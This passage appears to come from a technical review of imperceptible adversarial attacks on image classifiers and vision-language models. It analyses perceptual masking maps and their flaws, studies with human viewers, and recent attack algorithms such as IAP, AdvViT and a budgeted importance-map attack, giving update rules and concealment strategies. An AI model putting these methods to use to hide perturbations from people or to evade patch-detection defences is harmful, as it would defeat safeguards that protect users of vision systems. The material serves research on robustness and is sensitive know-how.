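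The table compares four maps on this field. The σ-map uses κ = 0.4 and the formula for colour images. IOI's weights are calculated on the assumption that the largest ratio elsewhere in the image is 0.5.

| Map | Outlier | Pixel directly beside it | Pixel diagonally beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 distance: local deviation | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| σ-map: largest change, in grey levels | 40 | 0 | 0 |
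| IOI: weight | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Sobel filter: response | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 |

The σ-map protects the flat pixels around an outlier by giving them a value of 0. A pixel to the left of the outlier has the outlier in its row, but its column is flat, so the smaller deviation is 0. A diagonal neighbour has the outlier in neither its row nor its column. The protection fails only if a flat pixel has one outlier in its row and another in its column. The Sobel filter instead gives 0 at the outlier, because the two sides of the outlier are equal, and a nonzero value at each neighbour, because the two sides of the neighbour are not.

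In IOI's map, an outlier also affects distant parts of the image, because every weight depends on the largest ratio. A white pixel on a dark field of brightness 0.1 has a ratio of about 1.4. Suppose the largest ratio would otherwise be 0.5, and the image has a faint texture with a ratio of 0.01. Without the white pixel, the texture is at 2% of the maximum and gets a weight of 0.14. With it, the texture falls to 0.7%, below the cut, so the attack can't change it. All weights that aren't cut shrink by 40%. Even an invisible speck can have this effect, because a pixel one grey level above pure black in an otherwise black window has a ratio of 2.8, the highest that a 3 × 3 window can produce.

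NVW hardly has this problem, because it divides by a sum over all pixels. IOI could be repaired simply by dividing by a high percentile of the ratios instead of the maximum, and capping the few larger values at 1. A program could protect the neighbours by giving each pixel the lowest deviation among its own window and the eight around it. In the example, only the outlier would then keep its allowance. This would also match Winkler and Süsstrunk's finding that the least varied spot in a noisy region best predicts whether people see the noise. Neither repair seems to have been tested in an attack, and no study seems to have measured how much visible noise outliers cause.

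### Smooth gradients

A sky that gets lighter towards the sun varies from pixel to pixel but has no texture. Suppose brightness rises by 0.01 per pixel along both axes, and take a pixel at 0.8. Its row and its column both contain 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.0082. The square root raises this to 0.09, and with κ = 0.4 the σ-map allows a change of about 7 grey levels. According to the luminance curve, people start to notice a patch on a plain background of this brightness when the two differ by about 5 grey levels.

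This slope is fairly steep, going from black to white in 100 pixels. Because of the square root, a slope one tenth as steep still has a bound of 2.3 levels. If the sky brightens exactly from top to bottom, each row is flat and the bound is 0, so the failure occurs only when the gradient is at an angle.

Rounding makes the problem worse because it turns a gentle gradient in an 8-bit image into flat bands, each one level brighter than the last. If the bands run diagonally, the σ-map allows a change of 3.5 levels in the pixels on either side of each step and none in the middle of a band. An attacker who uses the full allowance would add noise along the edges between bands.

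Other maps have the same flaw to different degrees. Under the 2018 distance, a change on the steep slope counts 17 times as much as one in texture with a deviation of 0.2, while the σ-map's bound is only 5 times lower on the slope. IOI gives the slope a weight of 0.17 if the largest ratio is 0.5. Even a JND map is affected by the slope, because the rows above and below the pixel differ by 5 levels. This difference raises the threshold from about 5 levels to at least 8.5 in the formula Wang and colleagues use.

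Nobody seems to have measured how visible adversarial noise is on gradients, and the closest published research is about banding from compression. *BBAND Index* (2020) predicts the visibility of the false contours between bands from the local mean and standard deviation, and from the length of the contour, because longer ones are easier to see. It also reports that banding remains visible in very dark areas, so it reduces the predicted visibility only at very bright pixels. A JND map gives black its highest thresholds, which would be a mistake for noise that follows such contours.

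IOI's cutoff removes gentle gradients but lets steep ones through. It might be better to measure how far a pixel departs from the slope around it. For example, xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ is 0 on any constant slope and large in grainy texture. The 2019 smoothing operator instead makes the noise itself vary gradually, so that a change of 7 levels brightens a patch of sky rather than covering it with grain.

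### Blur

Blur lowers the local standard deviation. If it halves the deviation, the 2018 distance doubles for the same change, but the σ-map's bound falls by only 29%, because it scales with the square root of the deviation (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). IOI and NVW divide by a total or a maximum from the same image, so if blur halves the deviation everywhere, their weights don't change, and an out-of-focus photograph gets as much noise as a sharp one.

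Real blur lowers some deviations more than others. Suppose a filter replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour in its row. Stripes that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 become a uniform 0.5, so their texture disappears. At a border between 0.2 and 0.8, the local deviation of the last dark pixel, whose window includes one bright pixel in each row, falls only from 0.28 to 0.19. The map then places even more of the noise on outlines, where a stray dot is easy to see.

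A 29% reduction is probably too small for fine grain. Legge and Foley found that a grating best masks another with stripes of the same width, and blur removes the fine detail that would hide fine noise. On the other hand, an observer may mistake the perturbation for a flaw in the original photograph. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that when an image is already badly blurred or compressed, people find it hard to say whether a perturbation has made it worse.

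Enlarging a photograph has a similar effect on the maps. At twice the width and height, a smooth shape covers twice as many pixels in each direction, so neighbouring pixels differ half as much and the local deviation halves. The two versions can still look identical when shown at the same size on a screen. The size of a three-pixel window on the retina depends on how the image is displayed and viewed. *Enhancing image quality prediction with self-supervised visual masking* (2023) notes that real masking depends on viewing conditions and display size, and that most methods outside dedicated perceptual metrics ignore this.

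Wang and colleagues' frequency thresholds come closest to fixing this problem, because they limit noise separately at each spatial frequency. A map could also compute deviations in windows of several sizes and allow fine noise only where fine detail exists. No study seems to have compared the visibility of map-guided noise in sharp and blurred copies of the same photograph.

### Clutter

Busy backgrounds hide things. In *It is hard to see a needle in a haystack* (2014), two observers looked for lesions in stacks of medical images. They correctly identified 97% and 80% of the stacks with a lesion when the backgrounds were simple, but only 26% and 34% when the backgrounds were most complex. The exact figures mean little with only two observers, but both did clearly worse against complex backgrounds.

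A high local standard deviation is still an unreliable sign that a background hides noise. A window with five pixels at 0.4 and four at 0.6 has a standard deviation of 0.099 however the pixels are arranged. The 2018 distance and IOI's map therefore give a checkerboard and a random scatter the same value, although one wrong square in a checkerboard is easy to spot. Wu, Qi and Shi (2013) found that models based mainly on the size of brightness changes set the threshold too low for irregular texture. The Sobel filter gives 0 everywhere on a checkerboard of one-pixel squares, because the pixels on opposite sides of each pixel are equal.

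JND research offers three repairs:

- Wu, Qi and Shi check whether the structure around a pixel recurs elsewhere in the image, and lower the threshold if it does.
- Wu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Pattern Complexity*, measure how many different orientations occur in a small region. Vertical stripes have one and gravel has many.
- Liu, Lin and colleagues (2010), in *Just noticeable difference for images with decomposition model*, split the image into edges and texture before they estimate masking, because earlier models confused the two.

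Attackers have made little use of these ideas and have mostly adopted simpler JND maps. *SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later attack on quality metrics, also filters its noise with a JND mask. No study seems to have measured how much less visible adversarial noise is in irregular texture than in regular texture of equal variance.

Local deviation doesn't depend on where people look, which causes a different problem with conspicuous objects. On a road sign in front of a hedge, the lettering has sharp edges and a high local deviation, so most maps allow large changes there. But people look at the sign first and read it, so they are more likely to notice a wrong pixel between two letters than one in the leaves. Some JND models include a prediction of visual attention, which could lower the allowance on the sign, but none of the attacks compared in *IOI* includes such a prediction.

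Dong and colleagues wanted their learned map to take account of what an image shows. The network that produces the map is trained against a second network that tries to detect altered images. The first network could always avoid detection by rating every pixel as too visible to change, so the training also penalizes high ratings. The procedure does not measure where people look.

### What counts as evidence of invisibility

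Many claims in this field rest on printed examples. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues conclude from a single photograph that people can't distinguish an image with their smooth noise from the original, even with magnification. A printed example can prove that an attack leaves visible specks, but it can't show that the noise is usually invisible, because the researchers chose the photograph and the reader sees it at whatever size the page allows.

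Similarity scores cover whole data sets, but a score stops being independent evidence once an attack has optimized it. Karli and colleagues, for example, minimized two different scores and reported both. The table gives their results for FGSM on ImageNet photographs at a 40% success rate against ResNet-50. LPIPS values are multiplied by 100.

| Processing after the attack | LPIPS | L2 |
|---|---|---|
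| None | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Minimize LPIPS | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Minimize L2 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Karli and colleagues acknowledge that each method looks best on the score it minimizes. The variance weighting never uses LPIPS, so its improvement on that score, though smaller, is better evidence that people would see less noise.

Even an independent score can fail to match viewers' judgments. In the IOI study, AdvJND had the second-best LPIPS on the videos, but viewers ranked it below NVW, the Sobel attack and plain FGSM. FACPA, an attack that uses a trained network to generate the noise, had the second-best SSIM and the second-worst viewer score. Flicker is a likely reason, since these scores are computed one frame at a time and several of the rival attacks flickered visibly. Averaging a score over an image can also hide a single bad spot that a viewer would notice.

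Studies with people differ in the question they ask.

| Study | People | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | Rate the distortion beside the original |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | 60 | Score the difference from the original |
| Clements and Lao | 86 | Rate altered images |
| Shumitskaya and colleagues | 685 | Choose the better of two altered videos |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | 15 | Say whether an image and its original look different |

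The IOI study is by far the largest, but it can only rank the attacks. The least noisy attack would rank first even if viewers saw noise in every video. The smallest studies can be more informative about whether viewers see the noise at all, and Zhang, Li and colleagues asked the most relevant question.

Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked four no-reference quality metrics, starting from 12 images. They optimized each image for a large change in the metric's score and a small visible difference, using one of four similarity measures to penalize the difference. For each combination of image, metric and similarity measure, they made 32 versions with different balances between the two aims. Participants saw an altered image and its original for one second each, in random order, with a grey screen for half a second in between. An image counted as below the visibility threshold if participants failed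 to tell it from the original 75% of the time. From each set of 32, the researchers kept the image below the threshold that changed the metric's score most, which gave 192 images.

They relied on people because they don't trust JND models for this purpose. Researchers have tested these models only on simple distortions, such as those from compression, and the models may have adversarial examples of their own. An attacker who optimizes noise against a JND map could therefore find noise that is invisible according to the map but easy for people to see.

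Their test has weaknesses too. A participant who answers "same" whenever in doubt makes the noise seem less visible than it is. Legge and Foley avoided this by making observers choose which of two exposures contained the signal. The grey screen also makes small differences harder to notice than a direct switch between the images would. Since they picked the most damaging image among those that passed, some of the 192 may have passed by luck.

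No structure-map attack seems to have undergone even this test. Zhang, Li and colleagues used no structure map, and according to their preprint, nearly all of their pixel changes were smaller than 4 grey levels out of 255. Changes that small can escape notice without a map, so a test of a map's value would have to compare map-weighted noise with evenly spread noise of the same total strength.

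## 2024 to 2026: where a fixed amount of noise should go

Dutta and Zhang write in *IAP* that the regions that matter most to a classifier's prediction are usually those where people easily notice changes. Textured regions can hide large changes, but those changes may have little effect on the prediction.

### A plain mug in front of a bookcase

Suppose a classifier has to label a plain white mug that covers a fifth of a photograph, with a full bookcase behind it. Changing a mug pixel by one grey level raises the loss by 6, and changing a bookcase pixel by one level raises it by 1. The structure map allows each pixel to change by up to 2 levels on the smooth mug and up to 8 on the books. The attacker can make at most 1,000 levels of change in total.

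| Where the noise goes | Share on the mug | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the image | 20% | 2,000 |
| In proportion to the map | 6% | about 1,300 |
| Only on the mug | 100% | 6,000 |

Following the map reduces the attack's effect by about a third compared with even noise. If the mug stood in front of a bare wall with an allowance of 2, the map would be uniform and the attack would have its full effect of 2,000. The clutter hides noise better, but it weakens the attack because the map moves noise away from the mug.

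This happens when the total is fixed, as it roughly is with Normalized Variance Weighting. When the map sets a separate bound for each pixel, clutter helps the attacker instead. Each mug pixel can still change by 2 levels, and the books raise the limit for each background pixel from 2 to 8. The conflict mostly disappears when a textured object stands on a plain background, such as a hedgehog on a white table, because the map then gives the most weight to the pixels that most affect the classifier's output.

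### A shared budget with a cap on every pixel

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, distribute a fixed budget according to what matters to the classifier. Their attack has three limits:

- The average change over all colour values is at most 4 grey levels out of 255.
- Each colour value i has its own cap, Eᵢ.
- Every value stays in the valid pixel range.

Shirian and Vadaei cap how much each pixel can change, drawing the caps at random from about 6 to 18 levels and using one cap for all three channels of a pixel. The caps average 12 levels, so an attacker who uses them fully can change only about a third of the image. A structure map such as the σ-map could supply the caps instead, but Shirian and Vadaei did not try this, so their results don't show what masking would add.

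Before the attack, the method computes an importance map from the unaltered image. For each pixel, it takes the gradient of the correct class's score and averages the absolute value over the three channels. It lowers the top 0.5% of these values to a common ceiling, so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate, and scales the map to an average of 1. Each pixel's importance, M, lies between 0.05 and 8 and is fixed during the attack.

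The attack maximizes the classification loss plus λ times a reward for spending the budget on important pixels:

R = (1/Db) · Σ (Mᵢ − 1) · |δᵢ|

D is the number of colour values, b the average budget and δᵢ the change to value i. The program replaces |δᵢ| with a smooth version that has a gradient at 0. Changes are rewarded where importance is above average and penalised where it is below.

Suppose two colour values have importances of 3 and 0.4, and each changes by 6 levels. They add 12 and −3.6 to the sum, or 8.4 together. If the attacker moves 4 levels of change from the second value to the first, the two values add 20 and −1.2, or 18.8 together, and the total change is still 12 levels.

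The attack runs as follows:

1. Start with random noise that meets all the limits.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and the reward together, and combine it with the gradients of earlier steps.
3. Move every colour value by the same small step, in the direction of the combined gradient's sign.
4. Clip each change to its cap and to the valid pixel range.
5. If the average change exceeds 4 levels, reduce all changes by an equal amount, stopping at 0, until the average is 4.
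6. Repeat for 50 steps, and keep the image in which the strongest wrong class has the largest lead over the correct one.

When Shirian and Vadaei left out the subtraction of 1 from the importance, the attack succeeded less often on ImageNet than with no reward at all (20.4% against 24.0%), even though the subtraction changes the reward only by a constant when the attack uses its whole budget. Steps 3 and 5 probably explain why. Without the subtraction, every pixel is rewarded for changing more, so the reward pushes all changes outward by the same step, and the projection then takes the same amount off again. With the subtraction, the reward pushes important pixels outward and the others back towards their original values.

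### What the importance map gained

The table shows how the result depends on λ. All the networks in the study had gone through adversarial training. The ImageNet figures come from 500 photographs and Swin-L, a vision transformer, which divides an image into small square patches and computes how they relate to one another. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 1,000 images and a convolutional network.

| λ | ImageNet: success rate | ImageNet: share of noise on the most important tenth of pixels | CIFAR-10: success rate |
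|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| 0.1 | 32.6% | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| 0.2 | 36.8% | 19.0% | 20.3% |
| 0.35 | 40.8% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 41.2% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| 0.75 | 43.0% | 24.5% | 16.9% |
| 1.0 | 41.0% | 25.7% | 14.7% |

Without the reward, the attack spreads its noise almost evenly. Concentrating the noise helps up to a point, but then the reward starts to outweigh the loss the attack is meant to raise.

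Shirian and Vadaei used λ = 0.2 for the main ImageNet tests, a value they had chosen on 100 separate images. Under the same limits, their attack beat the best of three standard gradient attacks by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points across ten networks on three data sets.

With the map shuffled at random, success on the 500 photographs was still 29.2%, so about 40% of the improvement at λ = 0.2 comes from distributing the noise unevenly, regardless of which pixels receive more. With the map reversed, so that noise on unimportant pixels was rewarded, success was 23.4%, about the same as with no map.

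A better search method can improve an attack more than the map does. Shirian and Vadaei also adapted ℓ1-APGD, an attack designed for a limit on the total change, to work within their own limits. Against Swin-L, the adapted attack succeeded on 69.0% of 1,000 photographs, compared with 36.0% for their own attack. They don't report testing the importance reward inside ℓ1-APGD.

The guided noise also scores worse on the usual measures of visual quality. Its average LPIPS over the four ImageNet networks was 0.051, compared with about 0.042 for each of the standard attacks, and its average SSIM was 0.937, compared with 0.946 to 0.950. Shirian and Vadaei say that the higher success rate doesn't come with better visual quality.

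This is partly because the budget fixes the sum of the changes, so their L2 size can still grow as the noise becomes more concentrated. A change of 4 levels at every pixel gives a PSNR of 36.1 decibels, while a change of 12 levels at a third of the pixels has the same average but a PSNR of 31.3 decibels. The importance map also does not account for texture. In the photograph of the mug, the noise would go on the smooth white surface, where people would see it most easily.

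### Placing a patch where both maps agree

Dutta and Zhang combine the two considerations. Their attack, IAP, changes one square region of the image and has no limit on the size of each change. It is a targeted white-box attack. It first scores every possible position of the square by summing, over the pixels inside,

J / Sen, with Sen = 1 / (σ + c)

J comes from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients in a network's last convolutional layer to estimate how much each region contributed to a label. The map σ is Croce and Hein's, except that Dutta and Zhang average the standard deviations over the colour channels first. Since the constant c is small, each pixel contributes roughly J · σ. On the mug, J might be 0.9 and σ 0.1, which gives about 0.09 per pixel. On books at the edge of the photograph, a J of 0.05 and a σ of 0.45 give about 0.02. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so books right beside the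 mug might still have a J of 0.4, and a σ of 0.45 then gives 0.18. The square therefore goes beside the mug, where local variation partly hides the noise and the noise still affects the prediction.

The square starts as an exact copy of the image beneath it. The loss has one term that favours the target class, one that penalizes the correct class, and a third that uses the 2018 distance with this new sensitivity. If p is a colour value in the square, each step changes it to

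p − η · ḡ · p · (σ + c)

where η is the step size and ḡ the gradient averaged over red, green and blue. All three channels of a pixel share ḡ and σ, so the pixel's saturation stays the same unless a channel is clipped. Dutta and Zhang write that Croce and Hein's similar rule has no colour constraint, although it too roughly preserves saturation.

The IAP test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with "toaster" as the target class and a square covering 14% of the image. The table compares IAP with PGD confined to a square of the same size and limited to changing each value by at most 16 grey levels. LPIPS and SSIM cover only the altered region.

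| Network | PGD: success | PGD: LPIPS | PGD: SSIM | IAP: success | IAP: LPIPS | IAP: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 0.24 | 0.79 | 99.5% | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 96.5% | 0.32 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Swin-T | 98.8% | 0.19 | 0.80 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Swin-B | 70.5% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 99.4% | 0.07 | 0.97 |

IAP had a higher success rate and better similarity scores on all four networks. Against Swin-B it took about 19 seconds per image, most of it spent searching for a position.

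Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning then looked at 20 pairs of original and altered images. For each pair, they could pick the altered image or answer that both looked clean or both looked altered. They correctly picked the altered image in 4.2% of the IAP pairs and 94.5% of the PGD pairs. As in Zhang, Li and colleagues' test, viewers who were unsure could lower the detection rate, in this case by answering "both clean". Ten pairs per attack is also a small sample.

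The comparison with PGD doesn't show how much the choice of position contributed. Dutta and Zhang attribute most of the invisibility to the update rule. When they replaced it with Adam, a standard optimizer, the attack succeeded slightly more often but the noise became much easier to see. Adam has neither the local weights nor the shared colour factor, so this test can't separate their effects either.

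The conflict between attack success and concealment returns when the perturbed area is smaller. Against Swin-B, a square covering 4% of the image succeeded 90.7% of the time, with a local SSIM of 0.78. At 2%, success fell to 72.2% and SSIM to 0.64. The attacker has to produce the same effect with fewer pixels, and the texture there can no longer hide the changes.

Noise was also harder to hide in face photographs, where LPIPS against the two Swin networks was 0.26 and 0.28, roughly four times as high as on ImageNet. This may be because smooth skin hides noise poorly, although the networks and target classes also differed.

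IAP's low visibility helped it against defences that look for conspicuous patches. After six such defences had processed the images, IAP still reached its target for 78.6 to 100% of them. Like σ-PGD, however, IAP updates each pixel separately, and Dutta and Zhang warn that this can leave a pixel unnaturally bright or dark beside its neighbours.

### Weighting whole patches of a vision transformer

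*Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Shi and Wang, 2024) uses variance in the hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only the top class. Its attack, AdvViT, works on the same 16 × 16 pixel patches that a typical vision transformer divides an image into.

The program applies the discrete cosine transform to each patch and changes only the 3 × 3 broadest of its 256 wave patterns. It then computes the variance q of the pixel values in each patch and uses

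weight = α · q / q_max

for those nine patterns, where q_max is the highest variance of any patch. All other patterns get a weight of 0. The attack multiplies random noise by these weights, finds how far it must go in that direction before the label changes, and then adjusts the direction to shorten the distance.

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the weights fall steeply. If a patch of books has a standard deviation of 50 grey levels and a patch of the mug has 5, their weights before scaling are 1 and 0.01. When a few patches hold nearly all the weight, the noise is confined to them, and the search may never find a first image that fools the model.

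The weights therefore need a minimum. Zhou and colleagues use the scaling factor α for this purpose and set it to 4, the best of seven values from 2 to 14. But α raises the weights of the books and the mug to 4 and 0.04, which leaves their ratio at 100 to 1. α also cancels out of the first noise pattern, because the attack divides that pattern by its length, so it can matter only in later steps. Zhou and colleagues don't test an actual minimum. A minimum of 0.1 would reduce the ratio to 10 to 1.

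They ran the stronger version of their attack on 100 ImageNet photographs, with and without the variance weights. An attack counted as successful if it found a perturbation with an L2 norm below 5 within the query limit.

| Network | Success, no weights | Success, weights | SSIM, no weights | SSIM, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 81% | 84% | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| DeiT-S | 63% | 72% | 0.977 | 0.986 |
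| DeiT-B | 60% | 60% | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| Swin-T | 52% | 70% | 0.973 | 0.984 |
| Swin-S | 33% | 34% | 0.956 | 0.972 |
| Swin-B | 46% | 50% | 0.962 | 0.971 |

The weights never lowered the success rate, whereas the σ-map in σ-PGD and the JND map in AdvJND did. With 100 images, a difference of a few points could be chance, but the gain on Swin-T is large. An attacker without gradients searches partly at random, and the weights may help simply by leaving fewer patches to search.

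Zhou and colleagues say the weights hide the noise in regions rich in fine detail. But the noise is coarse, with at most one full wave across a patch in either direction. Masking is strongest between patterns of the same scale, so the fine print on a row of book spines would hide this noise less well than the print's variance suggests.

### The price of leaving pixels out

A map that gives smooth regions very low weights nearly excludes them, as a mask would. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, measured what an attacker loses by leaving some pixels unperturbed. They confined three attacks to a region in the centre of the image, chosen without regard to texture or importance, and shrank that region in steps. They used 50 ImageNet photographs and one network, InceptionV3.

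| Mask setting | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (whole image) | 76% | 100% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 72% | 100% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 36% | 72% |

For FGSM, these are the images on which the network's confidence in its label fell by at least half. For PGD and C&W, they are the images the network misclassified within 250 steps.

Reddy and Gujral's measurements suggest that the setting is the share of the image's width and height that the attack may change, rather than the share of pixels, as they describe it. FGSM changes nearly every permitted pixel by the same amount, so its average change should fall in proportion to the permitted area. At a setting of 0.25 it fell by 93.7%, which fits an area of one sixteenth, and the other two settings fit the same pattern. The smallest mask therefore probably let the attacker change only about 6% of the pixels, which makes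 C&W's 72% impressive.

Quality improved only slightly for the stronger attacks. At the smallest setting, the average change fell by 70% for PGD and 60% for C&W, but SSIM improved by only 0.12% and 0.01%. SSIM improved by 8.7% for FGSM. PGD made more extreme changes to compensate for the smaller area, and the range between its lowest and highest change nearly quadrupled. PGD also needed more than twenty times as many steps.

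According to the abstract, PSNR also rises, but the reported changes are close to zero for all three attacks. For FGSM this can't be right, because changing only a sixteenth of the pixels by the same amount should raise PSNR by about 12 decibels.

### One bound for flat and textured regions

Applying the same bound to every pixel has a drawback that Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) encountered in *VIP*. *VIP* attacks vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. The attack is meant to protect privacy by hiding an object in a marked region from the model while leaving the rest of the image readable. It reduces the attention that the model's image encoder gives to patches in that region and weakens the information those patches pass on.

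They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs and then asked each model whether the object was in the picture. The table shows how often each model still detected the object under three limits on the size of the change.

| Largest change | BLIP2-T5: detected | BLIP2-T5: SSIM | Instruct-BLIP: detected | Instruct-BLIP: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 grey levels | 30.8% | 0.938 | 39.6% | 0.937 |
| 51 grey levels | 12.2% | 0.804 | 7.9% | 0.638 |
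| No limit | 6.1% | 0.893 | 10.5% | 0.864 |

The tight bound gave the best image quality but often failed to hide the object. Surprisingly, the images scored worse on both SSIM and LPIPS with a bound of 51 levels than with no bound.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues explain this by texture. In their examples, the noise is easier to see in flat, uniform areas than in textured ones. They suggest that different regions need different budgets, and that a high bound shared by all regions makes the noise too visible in the flat ones. This is the argument for using a structure map, although their experiments didn't use one.

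The experiment supports the argument only indirectly. The unbounded attack could have used any perturbation available to the bounded one, so the difference must come from which perturbations each search found. Perhaps the unbounded search made a few very large changes where they had the most effect, while the bounded one had to spread its noise more widely, including over flat areas. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues didn't measure the noise by region or try separate bounds.

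### Smooth objects are easier to attack

*OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) compares whole images instead of regions. It reports that images are easier to attack when the object is small or the image has weak texture and low contrast. In its examples, low-contrast underwater photographs of sturgeon were generally easier to attack than clear ones taken above the surface, and photographs with a small harp were easier than those with a large one.

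Their measure, object texture intensity (OTI), combines the two properties:

OTI = (1/N) · Σ |Sobel response|, summed over the object

N is the number of values in the image. An object that covers 30% of the image with an average response of 0.4 has an OTI of 0.12. One that covers 10% with a response of 0.2 has an OTI of 0.02, so by this measure, the second image is easier to attack. Background texture doesn't count, so the mug in front of the bookcase has a low OTI however crowded the shelves are.

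Liang and colleagues tested the measure by attacking the images with the lowest OTI and comparing the success rate with that for randomly chosen images. They call the measure model-free because it needs no classifier, although on ImageNet a trained network finds the object first. They report that the measure worked for many attacks and networks, including adversarially trained networks.

They give two explanations. First, a small or faint object provides less evidence for its class, so the image starts closer to the point where the classifier's answer changes. Second, adversarial noise consists largely of medium and fine detail, so strong texture in the object helps the classifier withstand it. If the second explanation is right, texture protects the classifier from noise in much the same places where it hides noise from people.

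This is a problem for methods that avoid smooth regions, because images with smooth objects need the least noise, but a structure map allows the least change on those objects. AdvJND fits this pattern, since it weakened FGSM most on FashionMNIST, where the garments are plain. In the extreme case of an object with perfectly uniform colour, such as a flat logo, the σ-map for colour images gives the interior a bound of 0, so the attacker can change only the background and perhaps parts of the outline.

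For less extreme images, the outcome depends on how steeply the map lowers the bound from textured to smooth regions. Suppose an attack must change an object textured like foliage by 12 levels in one image, and an object as smooth as a clear sky by only 3 in another. In the earlier σ-map example, with κ = 0.4, the bounds were 23 levels for foliage and 6 for sky. Both attacks succeed, since each bound is about twice the change needed. If the bound were proportional to the standard deviation, without the square root, the sky would get less than half a level, and the image with the smooth object would become the harder one to attack even though it needs the smaller change.

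OTI compares images, so it doesn't prove that a change to a smooth part of a photograph affects the classifier more than the same change to a textured part. No study seems to have run a structure-map attack on images sorted by OTI, which would show how often the map prevents an otherwise easy attack. An attacker may not need a map for the easiest images. If a change of 2 levels everywhere fools the classifier, it is already below the visibility threshold on a plain mid-grey background.
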